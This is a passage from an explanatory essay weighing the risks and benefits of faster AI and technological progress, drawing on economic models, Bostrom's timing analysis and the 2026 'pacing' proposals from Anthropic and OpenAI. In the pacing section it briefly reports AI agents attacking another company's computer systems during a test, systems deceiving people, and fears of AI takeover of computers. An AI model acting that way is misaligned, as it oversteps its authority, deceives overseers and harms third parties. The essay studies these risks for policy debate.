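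- **Extra consumption loses its value quickly enough (γ > 1).** If γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing. Above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before. At 1 or below, people never buy enough safety, and catastrophe is certain. The simulation uses 1.5, which is a common estimate.
- **Governments choose the best policy.** They may be impatient, but they have to weigh consumption against safety correctly.

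In this model, a sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise the chance of survival by only about 0.7 percentage points, because people would skip ten years of state risk. If the leap itself carried an extra 1.1% risk of catastrophe, the gain would disappear.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider transition risk, where the answer depends on whether risk rises more than proportionally with speed. They find that good policy makes speed safer than it looks in the table above, because people facing more danger at once have more reason to spend on safety. One safety measure may also cover many experiments, as when testing sewage for new viruses protects people from every laboratory in a city. But protective equipment helps only in the laboratory that buys it, so the model probably understates the danger of speed where each laboratory needs its own protection.

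The assumption about policy is the weakest of the three. In a 2019 forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's original paper, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one participant objected that countries spend money on dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, and that this fear doesn't go away when they get richer. This is a strong objection, because the United States and the Soviet Union built most of their nuclear weapons while their citizens were becoming much richer.

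Trammell and Aschenbrenner also show how their own result can reverse. Suppose safety improves only with time, however fast technology advances, perhaps because treaties and habits take decades to develop. Then civilisation has a chance of surviving forever if technology grows slowly enough, but catastrophe is certain if it grows too fast. This is essentially a mathematical version of MacAskill and Moorhouse's worry about slow institutions.

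The model also gives little support to Andreessen's opposition to regulation. In the model, the danger falls because governments eventually restrict risky technology severely, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their paper is not an argument against such restrictions.

The latest version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes that the safest rate of growth is typically above zero and "may easily be high". 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary on that version, claims that slower progress is safer only under "extremely narrow conditions". But a passage it quotes from the paper says that faster growth increases transition risk whenever risk rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments, which doesn't sound like a narrow condition. Even if the safest rate of growth is above zero, today's rate could be above or below it.

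### What about engineered viruses?

In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) similarly weighs how much science adds to incomes and health against the harm that would follow if it let many more people engineer deadly viruses. Leaving aside the end of civilisation, he finds that faster science is worthwhile if these new dangers kill less than an extra 0.15% of the population each year, or about 12 million people at today's population.

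He bases his estimate of the danger on a forecasting tournament with about 170 participants, half of them superforecasters and half specialists in subjects such as biosecurity. They discussed the questions and revised their answers. The median superforecaster gave a 4% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and the median specialist gave about 10%.

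Both groups' forecasts fall well below the break-even point. Even if the pandemic the specialists feared killed 10% of humanity, a 10% chance of it would mean average expected deaths of only about 0.014% of the population a year until 2100. So if civilisation is sure to survive, the case for faster science looks strong.

The case for faster progress is much weaker if civilisation might not survive. Clancy calculates that the specialists' estimate of the yearly risk of extinction is 140 times the superforecasters'. In one version of his model, the specialists' estimate implies that faster science is not worth the risk if the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of today's total wellbeing. With the superforecasters' estimate, the future would have to be worth vastly more than that for the same conclusion to hold.

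Clancy leans towards the superforecasters. Their good records are on short-term questions, and no one has a record of forecasting human extinction. The specialists know more biology, though people who already fear pandemics may be more likely to become specialists in them. The two groups disagree too much for the model to support a confident conclusion about extinction.

The timing of defences matters too. Suppose that dangerous viruses become easy to make in 2040, good defences arrive in 2070, and the risk of catastrophe in between is 0.2% a year. The total risk over those 30 years is 5.8%. If faster science brings only the viruses forward by five years, the total rises to 6.8%. If it brings only the defences forward by five years, the total falls to 4.9%. If it brings both forward equally, the total stays the same.

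Clancy describes how faster science could raise the risk. A philanthropist might speed up university biology while the best defences depend on AI companies that work to their own schedule, which would bring the weapons sooner without speeding up the defences. But he also reviews some evidence that science could eventually reduce the danger, in which case speeding up all of biology might shorten the dangerous period. His break-even result for ordinary deaths also holds when he allows for better science making each year safer.

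### Is it dangerous to stand still?

If the yearly risk of catastrophe stays above some fixed level forever, catastrophe will eventually happen. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a world that repeatedly returns to its 1924 technology. Each time, people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century, and eventually one would end in catastrophe. Aschenbrenner claimed in the first version of the paper that even brief stagnation could do lasting harm to humanity's prospects.

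However, a stagnant civilisation could survive for centuries before a catastrophe. If the risk were 0.1% a year, it would have a 90% chance of surviving a century and a 50% chance of surviving nearly 700 years. A ten-year pause would add only about one percentage point of risk. If researchers used those ten years to make the next big step more than one percentage point safer, the pause would be worthwhile on safety grounds alone. The argument is therefore much stronger against permanent stagnation than against a short pause.

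It also assumes that the danger can fall only if technology advances, which isn't always true. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has roughly 12,000 now, mainly because governments agreed to dismantle many of them.

Bostrom fears dangerous inventions but opposes giving up technological progress altogether. He thinks that stopping all invention everywhere is unrealistic, and that permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe because humanity would lose most of what it could have achieved. The second objection depends on the value of that lost future, so it would apply even if stagnation were perfectly safe.

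Limits to growth create a further problem for the economic model, which needs technology to keep advancing forever. In the simulation, once the yearly risk has peaked, each 32-fold advance in technology only halves it. If technology stopped at a million times its level at the peak, the risk would settle at about a sixteenth of its highest value, or roughly 1% a century. That would be fairly safe for a long time, but catastrophe would still be certain eventually unless people found a way to reduce the risk without further growth.

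### Which facts decide between the models?

Whether faster progress raises or lowers the risk depends mostly on how much of the danger comes from technology that already exists, because faster progress can protect people only from risks that accumulate while they wait. If Ord's estimates are roughly right, AI accounts for more than half of the existential risk in the next century, and most of that comes from systems nobody has built yet. This counts against rushing to build them, although his figures are judgements rather than measurements.

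It also matters whether safety depends on technology or on time. The nuclear arms race gives some support to both sides. According to Bostrom, American war plans leaned much more towards a first strike before the mid-1960s, by which time both superpowers had weapons that could survive an attack. Missile submarines did the most to make the standoff more stable, because an enemy could hardly find and destroy them all at once. Having them earlier would probably have shortened a very dangerous period. But treaties to limit the spread of nuclear weapons took years to negotiate, and faster engineering wouldn't have made diplomats agree any sooner.

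Researchers could compare how quickly AI capabilities and safeguards improve when companies spend more on both. Faster progress might add little transition risk if better AI made its own safeguards easier to build and test. But if safeguards still required years of experience with each generation of systems, doubling the pace would halve the experience people gained before the next generation arrived.

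## How much risk is faster progress worth?

Suppose everyone agreed that speeding up AI would add five percentage points to the chance of human extinction, and on how much richer and healthier people would be if humanity survived. They could still disagree about whether to do it, because the answer depends partly on how much they value extra income and years of life, and on whether they count people who don't exist yet.

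### Would it be worth risking extinction to get richer?

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. (He says he made up the 1%.) People can switch it off whenever they like and keep the income they have reached. They should run it for another year as long as

yearly risk × v ≤ yearly growth,

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6. A 1% risk therefore costs them the equivalent of 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% they gain. But v rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money. They should stop when it reaches 10.

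How soon that happens depends on the utility function, which gives the wellbeing u that people get from consumption c:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + ln c if γ = 1.

The constant ū sets how much better life is than death, and γ, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 2 and today's consumption is set to 1, the formula becomes 7 − 1/c. Wellbeing is then 6 today and can never reach 7, however rich people get.

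| γ | Years of running the AI | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

At 1.5, the value in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, the same formula gives about eight years and a risk of 8%. The facts about the AI are the same in every case, but changing them would also change the answer. If the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, it would be as bad as losing 12% of consumption, and people shouldn't switch the AI on at all.

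Jones finds the first row hard to accept. If γ is 1 or less, any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite consumption. This implication is a good reason to doubt that wellbeing rises without limit as people get richer.

### Why do longer lives matter more than higher incomes?

In a second model, Jones replaces the yearly risk with a single risk when people first use the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With it, consumption grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite immediately, and the death rate may fall by half. The table shows the largest risk of extinction worth accepting:

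| What the AI brings | γ close to 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption and half the death rate | 95% | 30% | 27% |

When γ is 2, infinite consumption raises wellbeing only from 6 to 7. If people would otherwise stay at 6, that gain would justify a risk of one in seven, or about 14%. But ordinary growth would eventually bring much of the same gain, so the justified risk falls to 7.1%.

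This limit doesn't apply to longer lives, because they add years of wellbeing. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year on top of the 1% death rate, so at a constant standard of living the future is worth 1/0.02 = 50 years of wellbeing. Halving the death rate raises this to 1/0.015, or about 67 years. A 75% chance of 67 years is worth the same as 50 years for certain, so longer lives alone would justify a risk of about 25%.

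This comparison assumes that the death rate would never fall without AI. If ordinary medicine halved it after 50 years, the same calculation would justify a risk of only about 16%. The case for accepting large risks therefore depends heavily on how much sooner AI would deliver the cures.

Jones also gives the distant future much more weight. With γ at 2, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption alone falls to 3%, but with longer lives it rises to 91%. Much of that increase comes from population growth, because births continue at the same rate while fewer people die. Even when he fixes the number of births, doubling everyone's lifespan would justify a risk of up to 50%, because twice as many people would be alive at any time. Someone who cares about improving people's lives, but not about adding more people, would have less reason to accept that risk.

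The model also leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. Tom Houlden adds it in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*. After correcting an error in his code in 2025, he found that a pause was best in some cases.

### What if only people alive today count?

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If AI could cure ageing and disease, each year of delay would lead to many preventable deaths, as Andreessen says. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calculates when waiting would still be worthwhile. He takes a *person-affecting* view, which here means counting only the interests of people who already exist. On that view, he thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a fatal disease than like Russian roulette.

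He starts with a choice between launching a superintelligence now and never launching one. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk of extinction below 97%. But if AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the break-even risk would be 33%.

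Waiting is a third option. Suppose that safety research reduces the risk p at a rate of r a year, while 2.5% of people die each year. Waiting stops being worthwhile roughly when

p × r = 0.025 × (1 − p).

The left side is the risk that another year of research would remove. The right side is a person's chance of dying during that year and missing a launch that would have succeeded. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, the two sides are equal when p is about 19%. People would therefore be accepting about a 19% chance that everyone dies, even if they waited the optimal time before launching.

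The best waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* depend on both the starting risk and the speed of safety research:

| Yearly cut in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
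| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk starts high and research reduces it fairly slowly. If research reduces the risk very slowly, waiting achieves too little, and if it does so very quickly, a short wait is enough.

These results depend on how people value their future years. Suppose the starting risk is 50% and research cuts it by 1% a year. In the table, the best choice is to launch now, but if people value each future year 3% less than the one before, they should wait 29 years. If they also expect life after the launch to be twice as good, launching now is best again. If, in addition, extra years become slightly less valuable as life gets longer, the best wait is 4.4 years. And if life has little further value after about 70, the wait should be much longer. Bostrom rejects that last view, since he thinks people tire of old age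 mostly because of the illness and loneliness that come with it.

Bostrom also considers what happens if safety research goes fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. In one scenario, the system arrives in five years and the risk starts at 50%. Research cuts the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first four months after the system arrives, 25% a year for the following year and 5% a year after that. The best pause is 16 months, the combined length of the two faster periods. If developers could also control when the system arrived, they should build it as soon as possible and then pause. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But the advice follows from the schedule he assumed, and nobody knows whether safety research would speed up at that point. It also assumes that developers could stop.

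Like Jones's result, Bostrom's depends on people having no other way to live much longer. He accepts that if ordinary medicine were about to slow ageing by 90%, waiting 50 years for advanced AI might lead to no more deaths than waiting less than ten years would now. His figures are therefore a strong argument against permanently giving up on advanced AI if nothing else can cure ageing, but a much weaker one against delaying it by a few years.

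A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that the paper assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems and that people would quote it as a general case for acceleration. Bostrom replied that he doesn't claim the person-affecting view is correct, only that it might be part of a more plausible view. That is fair, but the rest of that view, which the paper leaves out, could reverse its conclusion. Even people who care only about the living might give weight to a parent's wish that their children and grandchildren survive.

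### What if future people count too?

Bostrom himself had set out the opposite case more than 20 years earlier. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates that our local supercluster of galaxies has about 10^13 stars and that each could support about 10^10 people. Each second of delay in settling them would then mean more than ten trillion potential lives lost, which sounds like an overwhelming argument for speed.

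He concludes the opposite, because galaxies last for billions of years. If the future lasts a billion years and each year is equally valuable, raising the chance of reaching it by one percentage point would justify a delay of up to ten million years, which is 1% of a billion. A utilitarian who counts everyone equally should therefore care far more about safety than about speed.

The two papers are consistent because they count different people. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that someone with a person-affecting view would have to put more weight on speed. Suppose a ten-year delay could reduce a 50% risk of extinction. In his 2026 model, the delay is worthwhile only if it brings the risk below about 37%, because 22% of people would die while they waited. If all future people count and the future lasts a billion years, reducing the risk to 49.999999% would be enough to justify the delay.

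Many people distrust arguments in which the stakes are this large. On Bostrom's figures, a billion-year future could contain about 10^30 lives, so an action with a one-in-a-quintillion chance of saving that future would be worth more than certainly saving everyone alive today. Nobody can estimate such tiny probabilities, so the argument could justify almost anything. This is a serious objection to relying on the largest figures, but delays can be worthwhile on much smaller ones. If humanity stayed on Earth and lasted only a million years, raising its chance of survival by one percentage point would still be worth a delay of 10,000 years.

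The objection is stronger if humanity remains in danger. If the risk of extinction stayed at 0.1% a year forever, humanity could expect to last only another 1,000 years, and avoiding a one-percentage-point chance of extinction would justify only ten years of delay. Bostrom's conclusion therefore depends on the risk eventually becoming very low, as well as on the value of future people.

Others reject the starting point because they think it is good to make people happy but not to create extra happy people, so a future without people would deprive nobody. This view removes the enormous stakes, but many people find it hard to believe that human extinction would be bad only because of the deaths of those alive at the time.

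### Does bringing progress forward help?

Toby Ord raises a different problem for accelerationists in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), published by the research organisation Forethought. He imagines all progress, moral and political as well as technological, suddenly moving ahead by one year. The effect depends on what eventually ends humanity.

Suppose the quality of life is 1 this year, 2 next year and so on up to 10, and then humanity ends. The total is 55. If each improvement comes a year earlier but humanity ends on the same date, people get 2 to 11 instead, for a total of 65. But if faster progress also makes humanity end a year earlier, they get only 2 to 10, for a total of 54. They reach the better years sooner but get no more of them, and they lose a year at today's quality.

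Faster progress would bring the end of humanity closer if people destroyed themselves with a technology they were bound to discover, or used up their resources, but it wouldn't change the date if the cause was an asteroid or the death of the Sun. Ord doesn't say which kind of ending is more likely, and he stresses that he isn't arguing against progress. He argues that evidence of past improvements in people's lives can't show whether faster progress is good overall, because we can't tell from it whether those improvements also brought the end closer.

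Accelerationists can reply that the possible gain is much larger than the possible loss. In the example, moving forward adds 10 if the date is fixed and subtracts only 1 if it moves, so advancing progress is worthwhile unless the chance that the date moves is above 91%. This is a good reply when progress leaves the danger unchanged, but a small increase in the chance of an early catastrophe could easily outweigh the gain.

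A reader in *Responses to Toby Ord's critique of progress studies* cites Aschenbrenner's argument that growth can make people safer. If so, progress might delay the end of humanity instead of hastening it. Ord would welcome such an argument but says people can't just assume its conclusion, especially since natural threats to human survival are small and progress seems to be creating larger ones.

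Discounting the future could also justify faster progress, because the losses would fall on people who live much later. Ord objects that this amounts to harming future people to benefit those alive today. His argument doesn't favour stopping progress altogether, though, because a society that stood still would never reach the better years.

### Who can accept a risk for everyone?

Bostrom's comparison with surgery leaves out the patient's consent. A person with heart disease can choose a dangerous operation, but launching a superintelligence would impose the risk on everyone. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström finds the accelerationism in Bostrom's paper abhorrent in present circumstances. In *Full speed ahead*, he writes that he is 58 and that Dario Amodei, as head of Anthropic, has more influence than almost anyone else on whether Häggström lives to 65.

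Accelerationists can answer that nobody asked dying people whether they agreed to a delay, so requiring everyone's consent would rule out both launching AI and delaying it. But most people think it is worse to expose someone to a deadly danger than to fail to rescue them, and a government that delays AI isn't causing anyone's cancer. That difference supports a higher standard of proof for launching than for waiting, but it doesn't support an unlimited delay while millions die.

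Adding up expected years of life also ignores how a risk is shared. In Bostrom's first calculation, a 97% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 97% of people, with the rest living for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would let a company kill 97% of people so that the rest could live that long. Jones acknowledges a similar problem in his model, which treats a 10% chance of extinction as equal to the death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, and he says that accounting for this could lower the acceptable risk.

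People's interests also differ. Bostrom thinks the old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from an early launch, so giving extra weight to the worst off would favour launching sooner. Jones's formula gives a similar result. With γ at 2 and a yearly risk of 2%, the average American shouldn't run the AI at all, but someone who consumes half as much should run it for about five years, at a 10% chance of extinction.

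It therefore matters who decides. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) finds that risks of a few percent could be rational for humanity to accept, but that selfish people who want to survive should accept even larger ones. An elderly executive who hoped AI would cure ageing might have good personal reasons to launch a system that was still too dangerous for everyone else. A public vote would give more people a say, but it would exclude young children and future generations, who would have the most years to lose.

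## Can the speed or order of progress be chosen?

Deciding how much risk to accept is only useful if people can act on the decision. Many accelerationists think people can't, because if one company or country holds back, another will go ahead. Their opponents think societies can slow a dangerous technology, or at least develop protective technologies first.

### Bill Joy and his critics

Much of the modern debate began with *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay in *Wired* by Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy worried about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology, which would build machines out of individual molecules. Unlike a bomb, an engineered virus or a tiny robot could copy itself. A small group might also be able to misuse these technologies with knowledge alone, whereas nuclear weapons require rare materials and large facilities.

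Joy doubted that defences would arrive in time, and thought they could be as dangerous as the things they defended against. Microscopic machines built to destroy dangerous replicators, for example, might attack ordinary living things by mistake. He therefore proposed *relinquishment*, which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies and some of the research behind them. He cited the American decision to abandon biological weapons as a precedent. He admitted that checking compliance would be hard, because companies would use the same knowledge for ordinary products. Inspectors would need access on an unprecedented scale, which would compromise some privacy and trade secrets.

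The philosopher Max More replied a month later in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He thought relinquishment was unworkable, because six billion people would never all agree to give up technologies that offered them health, wealth and military power. People hadn't even stopped the spread of nuclear weapons, which are comparatively easy to detect. If only responsible people held back, the most powerful tools would end up with irresponsible people. He also thought relinquishment was unethical, because billions of people would go on suffering from diseases that the new technologies might cure.

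More went further and said he would object to relinquishment even if it improved humanity's chances of survival, because he valued knowledge and self-improvement above mere survival. Few people would share that ranking, but his practical objection doesn't depend on it.

Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, also thought a general halt was unrealistic. He preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which developers avoid particular dangerous designs, for example by building nanomachines that stop working without some rare ingredient. Max More accepted this as a voluntary precaution but expected careless developers to ignore it, so he wanted open societies to develop the technologies first, along with defences against them.

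Later events haven't settled the argument. Nobody banned self-replicating nanomachines, but nobody has managed to build them either.

### Is progress inevitable?

More's practical objection is one version of a broader argument:

1. Once the necessary knowledge and tools exist, several people can usually make the same invention.
2. Companies and countries that hold back lose out to those that go ahead.
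3. Therefore someone will develop any sufficiently useful technology, whatever anyone else decides.

There is good evidence for the first premise. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who reviewed the arguments for explosive growth in 2023, later joined Matthew Barnett in founding Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. In a 2025 essay, *The future of AI is already written*, the three compare humanity to a stream running down a valley rather than a captain steering a ship. They point out that civilisations in the Americas and the Old World developed many of the same things without contact. They conclude that full automation will come, and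 that the only real choice is whether to hasten it or wait for others to start it.

Simultaneous invention shows that a single inventor can rarely prevent a technology, but it doesn't rule out delaying one by agreement or law. If the second inventor is two years behind the first, stopping the first delays the invention by two years, and the argument over speed is about such delays. Lists of inventions also leave out technologies that people could have developed but didn't, so we can't use them to estimate how often restraint succeeds.

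The second premise depends on the rules of the competition. A company that gave up CFCs on its own would have lost customers to its rivals, but the 1987 agreement to protect the ozone layer applied to the rivals too.

### When has restraint held?

In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different species. The moratorium held until February 1975, when about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety rules under which most of the work could resume. Only a few laboratories could do these experiments, and those laboratories relied on public funding and had to wait only months. Asilomar is therefore a good precedent for a short pause with a clear way to end it, but not for abandoning a technology permanently.

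Restraint on human cloning has lasted much longer. Scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and thirty years later there is still no confirmed case of a cloned child. Many countries have banned human cloning, but there was never much demand for it, and most attempts to clone animals fail. A ban is harder to maintain when one determined scientist can break it. In 2018, He Jiankui showed this by announcing the birth of gene-edited twins in China. A Chinese court sent him to prison, and his experiment didn't start a race to produce more gene-edited children.

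Joy's example is less encouraging than he suggested. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, and three years later countries agreed on a treaty banning them. The treaty had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. The United States gave up little, because it already had nuclear weapons, and its decision didn't depend on the Soviet Union doing the same.

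Nuclear power is the best evidence that people can hold back a valuable technology. American utilities ordered no new reactors for about 30 years after 1978, because of high costs, slow regulation and public fear. But France got about three quarters of its electricity from reactors by 1990, so the slowdown was not global. Americans could also do without new reactors by burning coal and gas.

Three conditions seem to matter most, and AI meets them only partly:

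| Case | Could only a few break the restraint? | Would others notice? | Was waiting cheap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA experiments, 1974–75 | Yes | Probably | Yes, it took months |
| Human cloning | No | Perhaps not at first | Yes |
| Biological weapons | At first, mainly governments | No | Yes, for countries with nuclear weapons |
| Nuclear power in the United States | Yes | Yes | Fairly, because of coal and gas |
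| The most advanced AI | Yes, for now | Large data centres, yes; better algorithms, no | No |

The last column is the most worrying for anyone who wants to slow AI, because companies and governments expect so much from the technology. These few cases suggest that restraint on AI is more likely to be a delay by a few large developers than a permanent worldwide ban. Restraint would also become harder if cheaper training let many more people build dangerous systems.

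### Changing the order of inventions

In 2002 Bostrom proposed *differential technological development*, which means speeding up protective technologies and delaying dangerous ones. On this view, the order in which technologies arrive matters as well as the overall speed of progress. In the earlier example of engineered viruses, faster science made people safer only if it brought the defences forward by more than it brought forward the viruses.

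Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, developed a similar idea in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, partly in response to Andreessen's manifesto. His *defensive accelerationism* (d/acc) favours technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack, without putting anyone in charge of everyone else. He wants faster progress on, for example, air filters, early disease detection, more secure software, and ways for the public to identify false information. He gives engineers something to build, which Joy did not, and he doesn't share More's assumption that advanced technology in general will protect open societies.

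Protective technologies can be hard to identify. An air filter is an easy case because it would be nearly useless as a weapon. An AI that finds flaws in software is much harder to classify, since its owner could repair the flaws or exploit them. Its effect depends more on who gets it first than on what kind of technology it is. If software companies have it for three months before criminals do, they can repair many of the flaws, but it could be disastrous if criminals had it first.

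Research can also have the opposite effect to the one intended. Methods for making AI follow instructions were supposed to make it safer, and they did help, but they also made it more useful, which attracted more investment. Joy had raised a similar problem when he warned that defences might themselves be dangerous. A reasonable response is to start with defences that are hard to misuse, such as cleaner indoor air, and to look more carefully at those that give their owners a new power over other people.

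D/acc also doesn't remove the need to slow some technologies down. Defences help only if they arrive in time, and nobody can fully test protection against an AI system that doesn't exist yet. Buterin accepted this in a 2025 follow-up essay, where he suggested that governments should be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two in an emergency. That would be far more drastic than anything the leading AI companies proposed the following year.

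### Pacing in 2026

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies began signing a public statement, "Pacing the Frontier". *Pacing* means deliberately controlling how fast the most advanced AI improves, without necessarily stopping it. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the list saved on 28 July, with 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Company leaders soon took up the idea. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that by 11 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed a voluntary pause with his staff and hoped that rival companies would join in.

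In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up AI research, and in July a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked the computer systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. The damage was small, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over computers across the internet.

He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, because AI systems were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's systems can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so he thinks researchers could greatly reduce the risk if they had an extra year or two. This is a serious problem for differential development, because some safety research can't be done until the capabilities it is meant to control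 exist.

Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would, with government support, coordinate their pace, and democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

On 30 November he went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still rejects a complete pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", but asks for a law that would include:

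- company risk assessments whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally
- compulsory tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders
- embedded evaluators at every frontier company
- a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help to improve its successors
- power to block models that pass certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety.

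Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei doesn't say where those levels should be. The law would apply only to frontier companies, which partly answers the fear that costly rules would crush small competitors, but it would still leave a few companies in control of the most powerful systems.

Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the company will wait 14 days before using new frontier models to improve future ones, and that period could grow.

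A few hours later, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Altman told his followers that this wasn't a natural position for him. "I love technology, and I love technological acceleration, but I love people more," he wrote, as quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*.

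OpenAI would measure capability partly by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word in a text. A model that always gives the correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower score. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while its systems became much better at difficult tasks.

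### How much time would this buy?

The AI Futures Project used a model of AI progress to estimate the effect of these measures. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the median results:

| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months until AI research is fully automated, and 3.5 to 5 months until AI can do nearly all office work |
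| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks |
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities arrive |

The six-week delay achieves so little because the company's research continues in the meantime. The first two rows assume that companies keep the waiting periods for as long as the rapid progress lasts. Lifland stresses that all the estimates are very uncertain. They probably overstate how well the 60-to-90-day wait would work in practice, because they apply it to every small improvement, whereas Amodei's rule would cover only significantly more capable models.

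Even so, the longer wait would provide less than half of the year that Amodei considers useful. If safety research cut the risk by 10% a year, as in one of Bostrom's examples, five months would reduce a 50% risk to about 48%, and two years to about 40%. Amodei's power to block dangerous models might allow more time, but nobody can estimate how much until someone sets the levels.

Lifland would prefer a limit on the computing power that companies use for AI research. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge whether a model is safe, and he thinks the science of risk assessment is too immature to avoid disputed judgements. Amodei's approach targets dangerous abilities directly, whereas a limit on chips would also slow useful work, and companies could partly get round it with better algorithms.

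Critics of pacing object for very different reasons. *The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier* (Kumar, 2026), published in TIME in September, opposes the idea itself. Tech Trenches, in *Same Song, New Ticker*, doubts that Anthropic's pause means much, because nobody outside the company can check when training would otherwise have started. In October, before selling shares to the public, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. The blog admits that this disclosure makes the delay more believable, since false statements to investors are illegal. But it also means that the delay was not a new sacrifice in November.

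Accelerationists also have a reason to support pacing, which fits Venkatesh Rao's advice to slow down to go fast. Accidents helped bring much harsher restrictions on nuclear power, and a serious AI accident could do the same for AI. Suppose a one-year delay made a 20-year freeze ten percentage points less likely. The delay would set progress back one year but prevent an average loss of two. The argument for a delay depends on how likely such a freeze is and whether the delay would make accidents rarer.

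### Why is it hard to slow down alone?

Companies that want to slow down face a *collective-action problem*, in which everyone would be better off if they all cooperated but each has a reason not to. Suppose there are five frontier companies. Each time one slows down, all five gain 4 points from a safer world, but the company that slowed down loses 10 points in lost business. A company that slows down alone is therefore 6 points worse off. If all five slow down, each comes out 10 points ahead. But a company that didn't slow down while the other four did would come out 16 points ahead.

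In this example, a promise isn't enough, because every company benefits from breaking it. A fine of more than 6 points would solve the problem. If instead each company preferred to slow down as long as the others did, they would only need to see what the others were doing.

OpenAI seems to think the companies are closer to the second situation. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI complained of often making safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, which it says put it at a real competitive disadvantage. But as Diario TI notes, OpenAI's proposal relies on agreement between companies and doesn't specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that cheated.

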